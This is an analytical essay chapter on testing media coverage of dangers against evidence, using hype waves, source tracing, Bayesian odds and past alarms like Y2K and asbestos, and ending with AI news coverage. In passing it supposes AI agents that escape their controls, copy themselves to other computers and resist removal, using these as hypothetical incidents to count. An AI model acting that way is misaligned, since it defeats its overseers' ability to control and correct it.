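A trend test follows one danger through time, while a share test compares many dangers at once to check whether the most harmful ones get the most coverage. In the classic 1979 study, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared newspaper reports of different causes of death with mortality figures. Their main result, according to a passage quoted in *Charting Death*, was that diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicides, but the newspapers carried about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases together.

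Each homicide received roughly 3,000 times as many articles as each death from disease. Articles about homicides also tended to be more than twice as long, so each homicide received at least 6,000 times as much space. *Judged frequency of lethal events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), a companion study, tested how well people judge the frequency of different causes of death and attributed some of their mistakes to this kind of lopsided exposure.

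The pattern has lasted. Our World in Data, a research publication, recently compared American deaths in 2023 with counts of articles from Media Cloud, an open database of news. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) summarises the result for the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Homicides and drug overdoses got more coverage than their share of deaths would predict, and cancer and heart disease got less. The similarity between Fox News and the two newspapers suggests that politics is not the main cause of the mismatch.

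A mismatch between coverage and deaths is not necessarily a failing of the press. Discussing an earlier comparison in which kidney disease was the most neglected cause of death, Nieman Lab (2019) objected that readers expect updates by the minute and there is too little to say about kidney disease to provide them. News covers what has changed since yesterday, and the number of people with failing kidneys has hardly changed. The share test shows that a newspaper is a poor guide to what will probably kill its readers, but it doesn't show that any of the articles was wrong.

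The result also depends on what the researcher counts as harm. *Seismic risk* (Devès, Le Texier and colleagues, 2019) examined 320,888 articles that 32 newspapers around the world published in 2015. It found that 71 per cent of the earthquake news went to only 3 of the year's 1,559 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, or about 0.2 per cent of them. Many earthquakes of that size occur under the sea or far from any town, so a comparison with deaths or destroyed houses would be fairer to the newspapers. It would probably still show that some deadly earthquakes got almost no coverage.

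For AI, the result depends on the choice of measure. AI has caused no extinctions, so if a researcher counts only harm that has already happened, any coverage of extinction is too much. If the researcher counts expected deaths instead, even the superforecasters' low estimate comes to roughly 400,000 a year for the rest of the century, and extinction would deserve a good deal of coverage. A share test can't settle which measure to use, because people who disagree about AI disagree about that choice. The test works much better for comparing harms that people can count, such as fraud, biased decisions and accidents.

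### Waves without more events

Lincoln Steffens, an American investigative reporter, claimed to have created a crime wave. He and a rival, Jacob Riis, competed for scoops about robberies, other reporters joined in, and New York seemed to be having a crime wave until Theodore Roosevelt, who then ran the city's police board, put a stop to it. Vasterman (2018), in *From Media Hype to Twitter Storm*, retells the story as an early example of a pattern that media researchers later studied systematically. A steep rise in stories about one kind of event may come from newsrooms, without any increase in the events.

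The classic study is the sociologist Mark Fishman's *Crime Waves as Ideology*, first published in 1978 and reprinted in 1984 (Fishman 1984). Three daily papers and five television stations in New York reported a sudden rise in attacks on the elderly for about seven weeks, and the story reached the national news. Fishman observed one of the television stations from November 1975 to April 1977 and collected newspaper and television reports of such crimes from September 1976 to February 1977. Comparing these reports with police statistics made it doubtful that there had been a crime wave.

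By Vasterman's account, the wave began when a television reporter combined three small stories, which would probably never have made the news separately, under the theme of rising crime against the elderly. Other newsrooms noticed the theme and looked for cases of their own, and in a city the size of New York they could always find some. Each new case made the theme seem more important and the next case more newsworthy. Politicians and officials responded with outrage, which newsrooms also covered. The crimes were real, but the reporting gave the impression that there were suddenly more of them.

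Police statistics on attacks on the elderly have the weaknesses of all police statistics. Kepplinger and Habermeier (1995), in *The Impact of Key Events on the Presentation of Reality*, therefore looked for events that the press can't influence, such as earthquakes. They called these "genuine" events and distinguished them from two other kinds. Staged events, such as press conferences, are held to get coverage. Mediated events would happen anyway but change because reporters are watching.

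A study that Vasterman describes compared coverage of earthquakes, truck accidents and AIDS before and after three key events, meaning events after which the press reports similar matters more often. The researchers expected journalists to return to similar events from the past, give more space to new ones, and make both seem very similar to the key event. Readers would then think that such events were becoming more common even if the number hadn't changed. Vasterman reports that the comparison confirmed these expectations, and that the press also published many more statements and opinions about the subject.

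In his preface to Vasterman's book, Hans Mathias Kepplinger concludes from this kind of research that the frequency of reports over a given period should match the frequency of incidents. This rule is too strict, because the first accident with a new technology can reveal more about its risks than the tenth. He responds more persuasively to the criticism that very few subjects allow such a test. Physicists tested the law of gravitation on bodies in a vacuum, he writes, and the law still applies to aeroplanes in the air. Studies of earthquakes can likewise show that journalists can produce a wave of coverage by themselves, but not that they produced any particular wave about AI.

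Press coverage can change many of the dangers it reports. Vasterman points out that some suicides may follow reports of earlier suicides, so coverage can increase the harm as well as the number of stories. It can also change what people count. *Distorting or creating reality* (Vasterman, 1999) describes official figures on sexual abuse that included everything people had complained about, from severe cases of rape to verbal intimidation and relationships between pupils and teachers. Heavy coverage widens the public's idea of an offence and encourages victims to come forward, so the official figures rise, as reports to the police did during the hunt for Stroble in Los Angeles. The rise may still be a good thing, since some of those victims had been suffering in silence.

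Counts of AI incidents can have the same problem. If one company discloses that its agents escaped their controls, others may search their own records and announce escapes that happened months earlier. The number of known incidents would rise after the first headline even though the agents' behavior hadn't changed. Some databases of AI incidents draw on news reports, so they are an even worse check on the news.

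Because of this difficulty, Vasterman stopped using exaggeration to define hype. In popular use, "hype" means overblown coverage, but *Media-Hype* (Vasterman, 2005) removes the value judgement and defines it only as a process in which one event sets off a news wave and the media's own working methods enlarge it. Vasterman tested the idea on coverage of "senseless" street violence in the Netherlands. He had already found similar interactions between coverage and public response in subjects as different as corruption and whiplash injuries (Vasterman, 1995).

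Vasterman's definition still required a researcher to separate news the media had created from news they had only reported. In 2009, two Danish researchers, Charlotte Wien and Christian Elmelund-Præstekær, objected that this distinction was clear in theory but impossible to apply in practice, because everybody who wants coverage now acts with reporters in mind. They proposed defining media hype by the intensity of coverage alone. But then a war or a terrorist attack also counts as media hype, an idea that Vasterman notes people usually greet with "disbelief and scorn". He now treats hype as a way of working that newsrooms switch to under certain conditions, including after real catastrophes. In that sense, a researcher could show that all the coverage of AI's dangers was media hype without learning anything about the dangers themselves.

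Even the original test cannot show that a hazard is minor. If stories multiply and events do not, the increase in coverage needs some other explanation, but the hazard may still be serious, and may have been serious before anybody wrote about it. *Prototyping through Key Events* (Brosius and Eps, 1995) examines how four violent attacks on foreigners in Germany in the early 1990s, at Hoyerswerda, Rostock, Mölln and Solingen, became key events and affected the selection of news. Besides those four, the federal criminal police recorded about 15,000 other attacks. A reader who dismissed the coverage as a wave set off by the press would have badly underestimated the violence.

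### Tracing the stories to their sources

In all of these waves, reporters relied on each other and on a few officials. Fishman found that news organisations took up each other's themes and that official agencies supplied the reports of incidents. Because they supplied the reports, the authorities could also enlarge, change or deny a crime wave. Much of what the eight New York outlets carried came from the same police, so someone who followed all of them might have felt better informed than they were.

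A researcher can test coverage by taking a sample of stories and recording what each one claims about the danger and whom it cites. The researcher then traces each claim to where it first appeared and groups the stories with the same origin. Suppose 100 articles report an escaped AI agent. Sixty cite the company's announcement, 25 cite a news agency's summary of it, and 15 quote an outside investigator. The 100 articles have at most two independent sources, and fewer if the investigator saw only the logs that the company chose to hand over.

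A search for research can also turn up several articles that describe a single study. For example, CSSLab's *Mortality risks blog* and the Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* both report the same study by Calvin Isch, a doctoral student, who found that newspapers amplify sensational risks such as terrorism and neglect chronic illness. Both articles add that chronic diseases account for 70 per cent of American deaths.

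Two sources are independent, for this purpose, if an error in one would not also produce an error in the other. Two laboratories that run the same test on different machines can agree and still be independent, while people at rival organisations are not independent if they have read the same report. The researcher therefore has to find out what each source examined instead of counting organisations.

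The communication researcher Annie Waldherr built a computer model of journalists who watch the news and each other. In Vasterman's summary, the simulated journalists produced news waves simply by adapting to what the others were reporting. The waves didn't need sources with a cause to promote, though such sources made them longer, more frequent and more volatile. This counts slightly against the theory that the industry or a few donors must be behind the coverage of AI. But coverage that arises this way may still contain no more evidence of a hazard than coverage driven by a campaign.

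Journalists seem to copy one another most when they know least. Anne Hardy, a Belgian political scientist, interviewed reporters immediately after the terrorist attacks on Brussels in March 2016. By Vasterman's account, she found that newsrooms imitated one another more when they were uncertain what to do. If that holds generally, stories about a new and poorly understood technology will be among the least independent in the newspaper. But the Brussels attacks were real, so heavy imitation doesn't mean that the event was invented.

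Once a news wave is under way, the absence of objections is weak evidence that the story is accurate. In 2005 the Portuguese media distorted an incident on a beach into a new kind of crime, a mass mugging like those reported in Brazil. Pereira Rosa (2018) found in *How a small-scale panic turns into an unstoppable news wave* that people tend to dismiss arguments against a wave while it lasts. A count of sources should therefore include those who disputed the story, even if they were quoted only briefly at the end of later articles.

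### A ratio for disproportion

A simple ratio puts the trend and wave tests into one number:

R = (growth in stories) / (growth in events)

Growth means the number after some date divided by the number before it, over periods of equal length. Suppose newspapers used to run 20 stories a month about AI agents that escaped their controls and now run 200, while an inspectorate that logs every escape used to count 5 a month and now counts 10. Stories have grown tenfold and incidents twofold, so R, the growth in stories divided by the growth in incidents, is 10 / 2 = 5. An R of 1 would mean that both had grown by the same factor, and an R below 1 that stories had grown less than incidents.

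R measures a change in coverage relative to events, so it can't show whether the earlier level of coverage was right. If newspapers had earlier given the escapes a fifth of the space they deserved, an R of 5 means that they have caught up. A critic who calls the coverage excessive because R is high is assuming that it was about right before, which is much the same assumption that constructionists made about marijuana. If there were no incidents in the earlier period, the growth in events can't be calculated, so R can't be either.

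The ratio also treats all events as equal. Suppose each of the 5 earlier escapes cost its victims £10,000 and each of the 10 recent ones cost £50,000. Monthly damage has risen tenfold, from £50,000 to £500,000, so if R compares stories with damage instead of events, it falls from 5 to 1. The same coverage now looks proportionate rather than hysterical. If average harm falls instead, perhaps because stricter rules add many trivial incidents to the count, R is higher when based on damage than when based on events. Researchers who publish such a ratio should say whether they counted events or damage, and ideally give both versions.

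R fails entirely for an event that can happen only once, because it divides by a count of past harm. People would agree that a local newspaper should cover an approaching hurricane heavily, although the hurricane has destroyed nothing yet. The newspaper is responding to a forecast, and R does not account for forecasts. For extinction, the count stays at zero until nobody is left to calculate R. A researcher can count near misses and smaller accidents instead, but must then argue that they belong to the same series as the catastrophe, which sceptics about AI do not accept.

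### What a wave of stories adds to the evidence

Readers who can't inspect the hazard for themselves still have to decide what to make of the headlines. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 9, one chance that the hazard is grave against nine that it isn't. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

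odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hazard is grave, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hazard is slight. Suppose a large wave of stories would appear in 80 per cent of cases where the hazard was grave and in 40 per cent of cases where it was slight. The ratio is then 2. A reader who began with a 10 per cent probability that the hazard is grave, which is odds of 1 to 9, would move to odds of 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Evidence with a ratio of 10 would move the same reader to odds of 10 to 9, a probability of 10/19, or about 53 per cent.

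All these figures are assumptions, and a reader who starts elsewhere will end elsewhere.

| Belief before the evidence | Equally likely either way | Twice as likely if grave | Ten times as likely if grave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 91% |

Theories of social problems imply that a wave of coverage belongs near the left of this table, because drama, competition and imitation produce waves whether or not the hazard is grave. Evidence as strong as that in the last column would have to be something that rarely happens when a hazard is slight, such as several outside teams reproducing a failure on their own equipment.

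On the same figures, the absence of a wave of coverage is also evidence. If a wave would appear in 80 per cent of grave cases and 40 per cent of slight ones, silence would occur in 20 per cent of grave cases and 60 per cent of slight ones. A reader who started with a 10 per cent probability that the hazard was grave should drop to under 4 per cent after seeing no wave. That drop seems too large, given how little newspapers cover kidney disease, which is a serious danger. Anyone who thinks silence is weak evidence about a danger should also put the likelihood ratio of a wave closer to 1.

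Intuition is least reliable when stories repeat. When pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose ten independent stories are each twice as likely to appear if the hazard is grave as if it is not. Their combined ratio would be 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, which would raise a reader's probability that the hazard is grave from 10 per cent to over 99 per cent, and a hundred such stories would leave almost no doubt.

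Now suppose that all hundred stories repeat one announcement. The first has a likelihood ratio of 2. Once it is out, the other 99 will follow whether the hazard is grave or slight, because editors can see that everyone else is running the story. Each of the 99 therefore has a ratio of 1, and multiplying by them leaves the combined ratio at 2. The reader should be at 18 per cent after the first story and still at 18 per cent after the hundredth, even though a hundred stories feel like far more evidence than one.

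News stories usually repeat part of an announcement and add some evidence of their own. A reporter adds evidence by calling an independent engineer before repeating the announcement, or by finding a mistake in it. A hundred stories therefore count as somewhere between one and a hundred independent reports, probably much nearer to one, and the only way to find the number is to trace their sources.

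A company's motives also affect the calculation. Because warnings also attract investors, a company might publish an alarming one in 90 per cent of cases where its product was dangerous and in 60 per cent of cases where it wasn't. The ratio of the two is then 1.5, and a reader who had put the chance of danger at 10 per cent should raise it to about 14. Bode and other critics of the industry in effect argue that companies would often publish such warnings even if their products were safe. That is a reason to discount a warning, but if the ratio is above 1, it can't justify thinking the danger less likely than before. A warning would be reassuring only if companies were more likely to publish it when the product was safe, and few critics claim that.

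### An event that has never happened

Weather forecasters can check their figures by gathering every occasion on which they gave a 10 per cent chance of a storm and seeing whether a storm followed about one time in ten. Nobody can do this for human extinction. There are no earlier cases from which to calculate a starting probability or a likelihood ratio, so Bayes' rule can make a reader's estimates consistent with each other but can't supply those numbers.

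Waiting will not settle whether the hazard is real either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, and another puts the chance near zero. If everyone is still alive after ten years, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 90 per cent chance and the second nearly 100 per cent, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 0.9. Somebody who had trusted them equally should now put 47 per cent of their trust in the first and 53 per cent in the second. A decade of survival would therefore be almost no evidence against the warning, even though it would feel like a refutation. It would be weaker evidence still if the warning had led people to prevent the harm, because they would then have survived a real hazard.

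People can learn more from smaller events if they choose beforehand which ones to count. Researchers who think AI could escape human control can state now which incidents they expect to see first, such as an agent that copies itself to another computer and resists removal. Sceptics can state what they expect instead. A later count of incidents would then support one side or the other. If the two sides choose their examples afterwards, nearly any incident will fit both accounts. No count will show how far the last incident is from a catastrophe, so the public will still have to weigh arguments about that.

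Plenty of the dispute doesn't depend on that distance. Evidence about AI and its coverage can answer these questions:

- When the press covered earlier alarms of a similar kind, how often did the harm arrive, and how often did it go unreported until too late?
- What share of AI coverage goes to extinction, and what share to harms that have already happened?
- Did AI incidents become more frequent or more severe, by a measure that nobody built from news reports?
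- Did one key event lead reporters to stories they would previously have ignored?
- How many independent sources are there behind a wave of stories, and what did each of them examine?
- Would those sources have said the same thing if the hazard were slight?
- Do the headlines give the dates, probabilities and speakers correctly?
- Did public fear rise after the coverage, and did people come to think the danger more likely or only think about it more often?

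## Past alarms whose outcome is known

If nearly every past alarm in the press had come to nothing, readers would have reason to discount the latest one about AI. Sceptics cite scares that came to nothing, while people who fear AI cite poisons that companies sold for decades. A fair judgement of either kind of case depends on what an honest observer could have known at the time.

### Alarms with little behind them

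In 1983 a mother in Manhattan Beach, California, told the police that a teacher at the McMartin preschool had molested her son. Interviewers asked hundreds of children leading questions, and some of the children described tunnels under the school and the ritual killing of animals. By the late 1980s American television programmes were warning of a secret nationwide network of satanists who abused and murdered children. The McMartin prosecution ended in 1990 without a conviction. In 1992 Kenneth Lanning, an FBI specialist in crimes against children, reported that he had found little or no evidence of organised satanic murder.

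An honest observer could have rejected the claim that the network existed much earlier. Some campaigners claimed 50,000 human sacrifices a year, when American police were recording about 20,000 murders of all kinds. The accusation against one school was harder to dismiss, because child abuse is common and adults had often ignored children who reported it. A careful reporter could have doubted the conspiracy and still waited for the trial before judging the teachers, but few did. David Shaw of the Los Angeles Times won a Pulitzer prize in 1991 for criticising the coverage, including his own newspaper's.

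"Killer bees" were a real hazard. In 1957 swarms of African honeybees escaped from a breeding project in Brazil and mated with local bees. Their descendants defend their nests in much larger numbers than European honeybees. As they spread north, American newspapers and films, including *The Swarm* (1978), warned of an invasion. The bees reached Texas in 1990, and they have killed people there. But from 2000 to 2017, stings from all bees, wasps and hornets killed an average of 62 people a year in the United States. The bees arrived as forecast, but they were far less dangerous than people had feared. Anyone could have learned this in 1978 by looking at Brazil, where people had lived with the bees for twenty years.

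### Hazards that the press reported late or weakly

In October 1924 five men died and dozens fell ill at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey making tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that stops engines from knocking. Some of the victims hallucinated, and New York newspapers called the product "loony gas". At a government conference the next year, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from exhausts would poison the public too, but so slowly that nearly every car would be burning leaded petrol before anyone noticed.

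He was right. In 1926 a government committee found no grounds for banning leaded petrol, and for about forty years the industry paid for most of the research. The United States began to phase it out only in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. People knew in 1925 that lead was a poison, but nobody had measured what small doses would do over many years. That justified continued coverage, but newspapers lost interest when workers stopped dying suddenly.

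The evidence on asbestos was better, and the public still heard little. A British factory inspector described the harm from the dust in 1898, and a government study in 1930 found lung disease in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined. Yet someone who judged the danger by the amount of coverage in 1950 would have thought it negligible. Television documentaries brought the subject to a mass audience in the 1970s and early 1980s, and Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. Because the diseases take decades to develop, they still kill about 5,000 people a year in Britain.

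### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Manufacturers objected, correctly, that nobody had observed any such loss. The United States nevertheless banned most sprays containing the gases in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production. A United Nations panel said in 2023 that the layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

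People who remember the warnings about the ozone layer but have noticed no disaster may conclude that the scientists exaggerated. This is the prevention paradox, in which a warning can look false because people heeded it and the harm did not come. Atmospheric scientists can answer this doubt with more than a theory, because they measured the chlorine and the ozone throughout and saw the damage begin, worsen and then level off as emissions fell.

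### The year 2000 bug

The year 2000 computer bug, also called Y2K, arose because storage was expensive in the early decades of computing, so programmers often wrote years with two digits. A program that read 00 as 1900 might miscalculate a payment. By the late 1990s, people feared failures in lifts, vehicles and power stations as well as old accounting systems. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls fears that electricity and water would fail and that bank records would disappear, wiping out both savings and debts. According to the Archives of IT, the research firm Forrester predicted serious failures in critical systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations.

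*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) puts the cost of preparing for the Y2K bug at up to US$500 billion worldwide. When 2000 began in Australia and New Zealand, the worst failure anyone reported was a bus ticket machine that stamped the wrong date. *Rankin On Thursday* (Rankin, 2000) noted that within a week some people were saying consultants had invented the bug. But John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, maintained that the world as we knew it would have ended if nobody had done any more work after early 1998.

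Countries that did little provide a test of the two stories. Italy's official body for the millennium bug first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe and the developing world ignored the problem. In November 1999 a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. All of these countries also had a quiet January 2000.

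Some invented figures show why Italy's experience is better evidence than America's about how serious the Y2K bug was. Suppose a country that repaired its computers, as America did, had a 95 per cent chance of a quiet January if the bug was serious and a 99 per cent chance if it was trivial. Those chances are so close that America's quiet January is hardly evidence either way. Now suppose a country that did little, like Italy, had a 10 per cent chance of a quiet January if the bug was serious and a 99 per cent chance if it was trivial. A quiet January there would be about ten times as likely if the bug was trivial.

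Defenders of the spending have three main replies. The first is that the countries that did little had fewer computers and so less at risk. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that places with older machines should have suffered more, because the fault was in old code.

The second reply is that these countries borrowed other people's work, and some certainly did. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations, described a network of officials and companies in more than 170 countries. Quiggin answers that borrowing could not have protected anyone if engineers really had to check every device separately, and that if borrowing did work, Australia should have tried it. His first point is a good objection to the alarm as the public heard it. His second is weaker, because somebody had to write the repairs before others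 could borrow them. But once manufacturers had written them, most organisations could sensibly wait for a free copy.

The third reply is that foreigners hid their failures. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, said many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems. People might hide a faulty payroll out of embarrassment, but they could hardly hide a national blackout. Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* records that Bennett's committee predicted in March 1999 that the worst effects would come abroad. That forecast failed in the countries that best tested it, and the committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath*, called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

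Much of this could have been known before midnight on 31 December 1999, but not two years earlier. In July 1998 Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, gave a 5 per cent chance of serious national disruption in Britain, 15 per cent of something less serious, 60 per cent of harm through business failures overseas and 20 per cent of no measurable damage. Those odds were reasonable for someone who had seen British companies spend hundreds of millions of pounds while Korean and Czech companies with similar equipment did nothing. The university then surveyed its own systems. Three weeks before the date, Anderson (1999) reported in *The Millennium Bug* that none of the faults found so far would have seriously harmed the university, even if everybody had ignored them until January. He still thought, with reason, that a bank might collapse. In the 1980s he had worked for one that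 installed software certain to fail and later spent a fortune fixing it.

Quiggin argues that the evidence on the Y2K bug was decisive by the middle of 1999. Consultants had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would occur during that year, mostly in systems that dealt with future dates. No critical system had failed, so he thought the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero. The weakness of this argument is that it relies on failures becoming public. Surveys found that over 70 per cent of American companies had already had some fault related to the bug, and the public had heard about almost none of them. But the companies had fixed these faults without inconveniencing anyone, so the surveys also support Quiggin's advice to fix most systems only after a fault appeared.

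Anderson's experience is also a small test of the press, because the same expert offered newspapers first a warning and then, with better evidence, a reassurance. He wrote that the warning got "massive coverage" and that journalists found the reassurance boring.

Officials had little reason to correct the imbalance. Quiggin explains that anyone who recommended waiting would be blamed if something broke, while anyone who recommended spending could credit the spending if nothing did. The prevention paradox can make a true warning look false, but it can also let people who raised a false alarm claim that they prevented a disaster. Quiggin writes in *Y2K* that twenty-five years later, neither side has changed its mind much and nobody has done a serious evaluation.

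Most plausibly, the Y2K bug was real and some large, old systems needed expensive repairs, but most of the remaining money was wasted. A comparison like the one with Italy isn't possible for human extinction, because an AI catastrophe in a country that took no precautions would reach everyone else.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Single cases can't show how often warnings are false. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that regulators overreacted to a danger, and judged the claim correct in only four.

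Hansen and Tickner explain their method for identifying false alarms in a later chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and took most of their cases from a few books and other works. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist.

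They concluded that the risk was real in about a third of the cases, including acid rain, which had damaged some high mountain forests. In another third, such as mobile phones and brain cancer, they thought the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that led to no regulation, disputes about one part of a wider risk, or cases where removing one danger would have created another. The four false alarms were the American warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, extra planting to offset a maize disease that came back weaker than expected, and the 1976 swine flu vaccination.

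The swine flu case shows that a warning can be both false and reasonable. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of influenza that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. A new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people were vaccinated before it became clear that no epidemic was coming. The vaccination programme caused some deaths. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the signs of an outbreak were clearer. An observer at the time could not have known that the epidemic wouldn't come, but could have asked why the committee never properly discussed that option.

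Four out of 88 is about 5 per cent, but this is not the rate at which media alarms turn out to be false. The four don't include the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, because health agencies never restricted the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but in press coverage the scare is one of the clearest false alarms of recent decades, since large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism. The sample also leaves out any warning that everyone came to accept as true, since it contains only warnings that somebody had called false. The first omission understates the share of false alarms and the second overstates it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

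Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study labelled uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. If Cox is right, some of the "real" third might have to be reclassified. If every case in the undecided third proved false, that alone would raise the number of false alarms from four to about 33, or 38 per cent. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers could sort the cases somewhat differently, but they still conclude that false alarms are far rarer than neglected dangers. The 88 cases can't support that comparison, because Hansen and Tickner did not collect neglected dangers by the same method.

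### False balance in climate news

The press neglected asbestos, but it covered climate change heavily and still understated the science. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, sampled 636 articles on global warming published from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. Of these, 340 discussed whether human activity was contributing to the warming. Just over half of the 340 gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural variation could explain all the warming. Another 35 per cent mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, which was closest to what scientists were saying. Only 6 per cent mainly cast doubt on the human contribution.

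Most of these reporters were following the ordinary rule that a fair article presents both sides, not denying the science. The rule misled readers because far more scientists supported one side than the other. Coverage matched the science fairly well in 1988 and 1989 but diverged from it starting in 1990, as a small group of sceptical scientists became prominent and politicians began to cite them. Industry groups knew the rule was useful to them. A plan leaked in 1998 proposed recruiting sympathetic scientists, training them in public relations, and measuring success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised doubts.

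The result is probably too harsh on the earlier articles. In 1990 the UN's climate panel expected that it would take a decade or more to unequivocally detect human influence in the temperature record, so a balanced article was easier to defend in 1991 than in 2001.

Boykoff and Boykoff also counted articles as biased if they balanced calls for urgent, compulsory action against calls for caution, as 78 per cent of relevant articles did. The journalist John Fleck accepts that false balance existed but objects, in *Boykoff revisited* (2008), that Boykoff and Boykoff confused what the science says with what people ought to do about it. He is right. Climatologists can estimate how much the planet will warm, but voters may reasonably disagree about how much to pay to prevent it, and a reporter should quote both sides.

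False balance is possible only where most experts agree. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction differ so widely that a reporter who quotes a believer and a sceptic may be describing the field correctly. But a reporter would be wrong to present a fact that all the parties accept, such as a break-in that a company has admitted, as a dispute between two sides.

### The argument from failed prophecies

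In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that warnings about AI are the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. His examples include a magazine that announced an age of famine in 1964, though obesity came instead, and writers in the early 1970s who thought the planet could not sustain 4 billion people, though it now has 8 billion. He also lists peak oil and the zombie apocalypse. He writes of such claims that "the question is not whether they are right" but why people make them.

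Some of his examples of false alarms are weaker than they look. He mocks a pundit who warned in 2019, a few months before Covid-19 began, of a catastrophic pandemic that would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths. His reason is that Covid-19 killed 7 million people over three years, but that figure includes only the deaths that countries reported. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021.

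The famine forecasts were wrong, but the prevention paradox applies to them too, because India and Pakistan adopted new high-yielding wheat in the 1960s partly out of fear of famine. Plant breeders had been developing the wheat since the 1940s, long before the magazine's warning, so the forecasters deserve at most a little of the credit for preventing famine.

Lewis makes an exception for nuclear war, which he says posed a real existential threat even though it, too, has not happened. If he is right, the failure of earlier catastrophes to arrive doesn't show that a warning about AI is false. He needs another reason to think that AI resembles overpopulation more than nuclear weapons, and he gives none beyond saying that nuclear weapons are unique.

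Past warnings of extinction are weak evidence of how reliable such warnings are, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. Failed forecasts of famine or economic collapse are better evidence, since people would have survived to report any that came true.

Quiggin (2009) points out in *An echo of Y2K* that after 1 January 2000, sceptics about global warming, a real danger, began to cite the computer bug as proof that experts exaggerate. He had noticed none of them doubting the bug beforehand. The two alarms sounded alike, but an observer in 1999 could have told them apart by looking at the research. Decades of published research supported the climate warnings, while hardly any peer-reviewed research had assessed how serious the computer bug was.

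Past alarms give some reason to be suspicious of AI coverage. They show that newspapers prefer warnings to reassurances, that sudden deaths attract more attention than slow ones, and that confident predictions of general collapse have a poor record. These are good reasons to distrust a headline that predicts the year of human extinction, but they don't show how dangerous AI is.

Lists like these can't provide a reliable rate of false alarms either. Every warning on Lewis's list except the nuclear one is supposed to have been false. The European Environment Agency made another list in 2001, of 14 hazards including asbestos, benzene and mad cow disease, according to Agriculture XPRT's *Late lessons from early warnings*. Hansen and Tickner describe all 14 as dangers that people neglected despite early warnings. So the share of false alarms is nearly 100 per cent on the first list, zero on the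 second and about 5 per cent among the 88. The agency lists the ozone layer as a failure to act in time, although many people would count it among the best examples of a warning that governments heeded.

A better method is to choose the warnings before looking at how they turned out. The sociologist Allan Mazur did something like this in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), which followed up fears about the health risks of technology from 1948 to 1971 and found that some were justified and others were not. Even if we knew exactly how often warnings about pesticides and food additives were right, that rate might not apply to AI, because somebody would still have to decide which past warnings resemble those about AI. Makers of leaded petrol and asbestos told the public that their products were safe. Many of the people who warned about the year 2000 bug were selling fixes for it. Neither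 is a close precedent for AI, because several AI companies warn that the product they are selling could kill everyone.

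## What the coverage of AI says and who supplies it

Some critics say journalists who write about AI repeat the industry's promises, and others say they frighten readers with killer robots. In the Guardian, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton called the coverage "sensationalised crap". Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, reviewed the research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He leaned towards the view that journalists repeat the industry's promises, concluding that industry sources led most AI news and that its tone was generally positive.

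Media researchers test such complaints with content analysis, in which they ask the same questions about each article in a sample and count the answers. The coders who answer the questions used to be people, usually students, but in several recent studies a language model did most of the coding.

### Studies that found optimism

J. Scott Brennen and his colleagues examined British coverage for the Reuters Institute in 2018 and found that nearly 60 per cent of articles centred on an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cites a Canadian team who found that newspapers treated AI mainly as business news and quoted very few critics. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, whom Nielsen cites too, reviewed 30 published studies, most of which found a steep increase in coverage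 and "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

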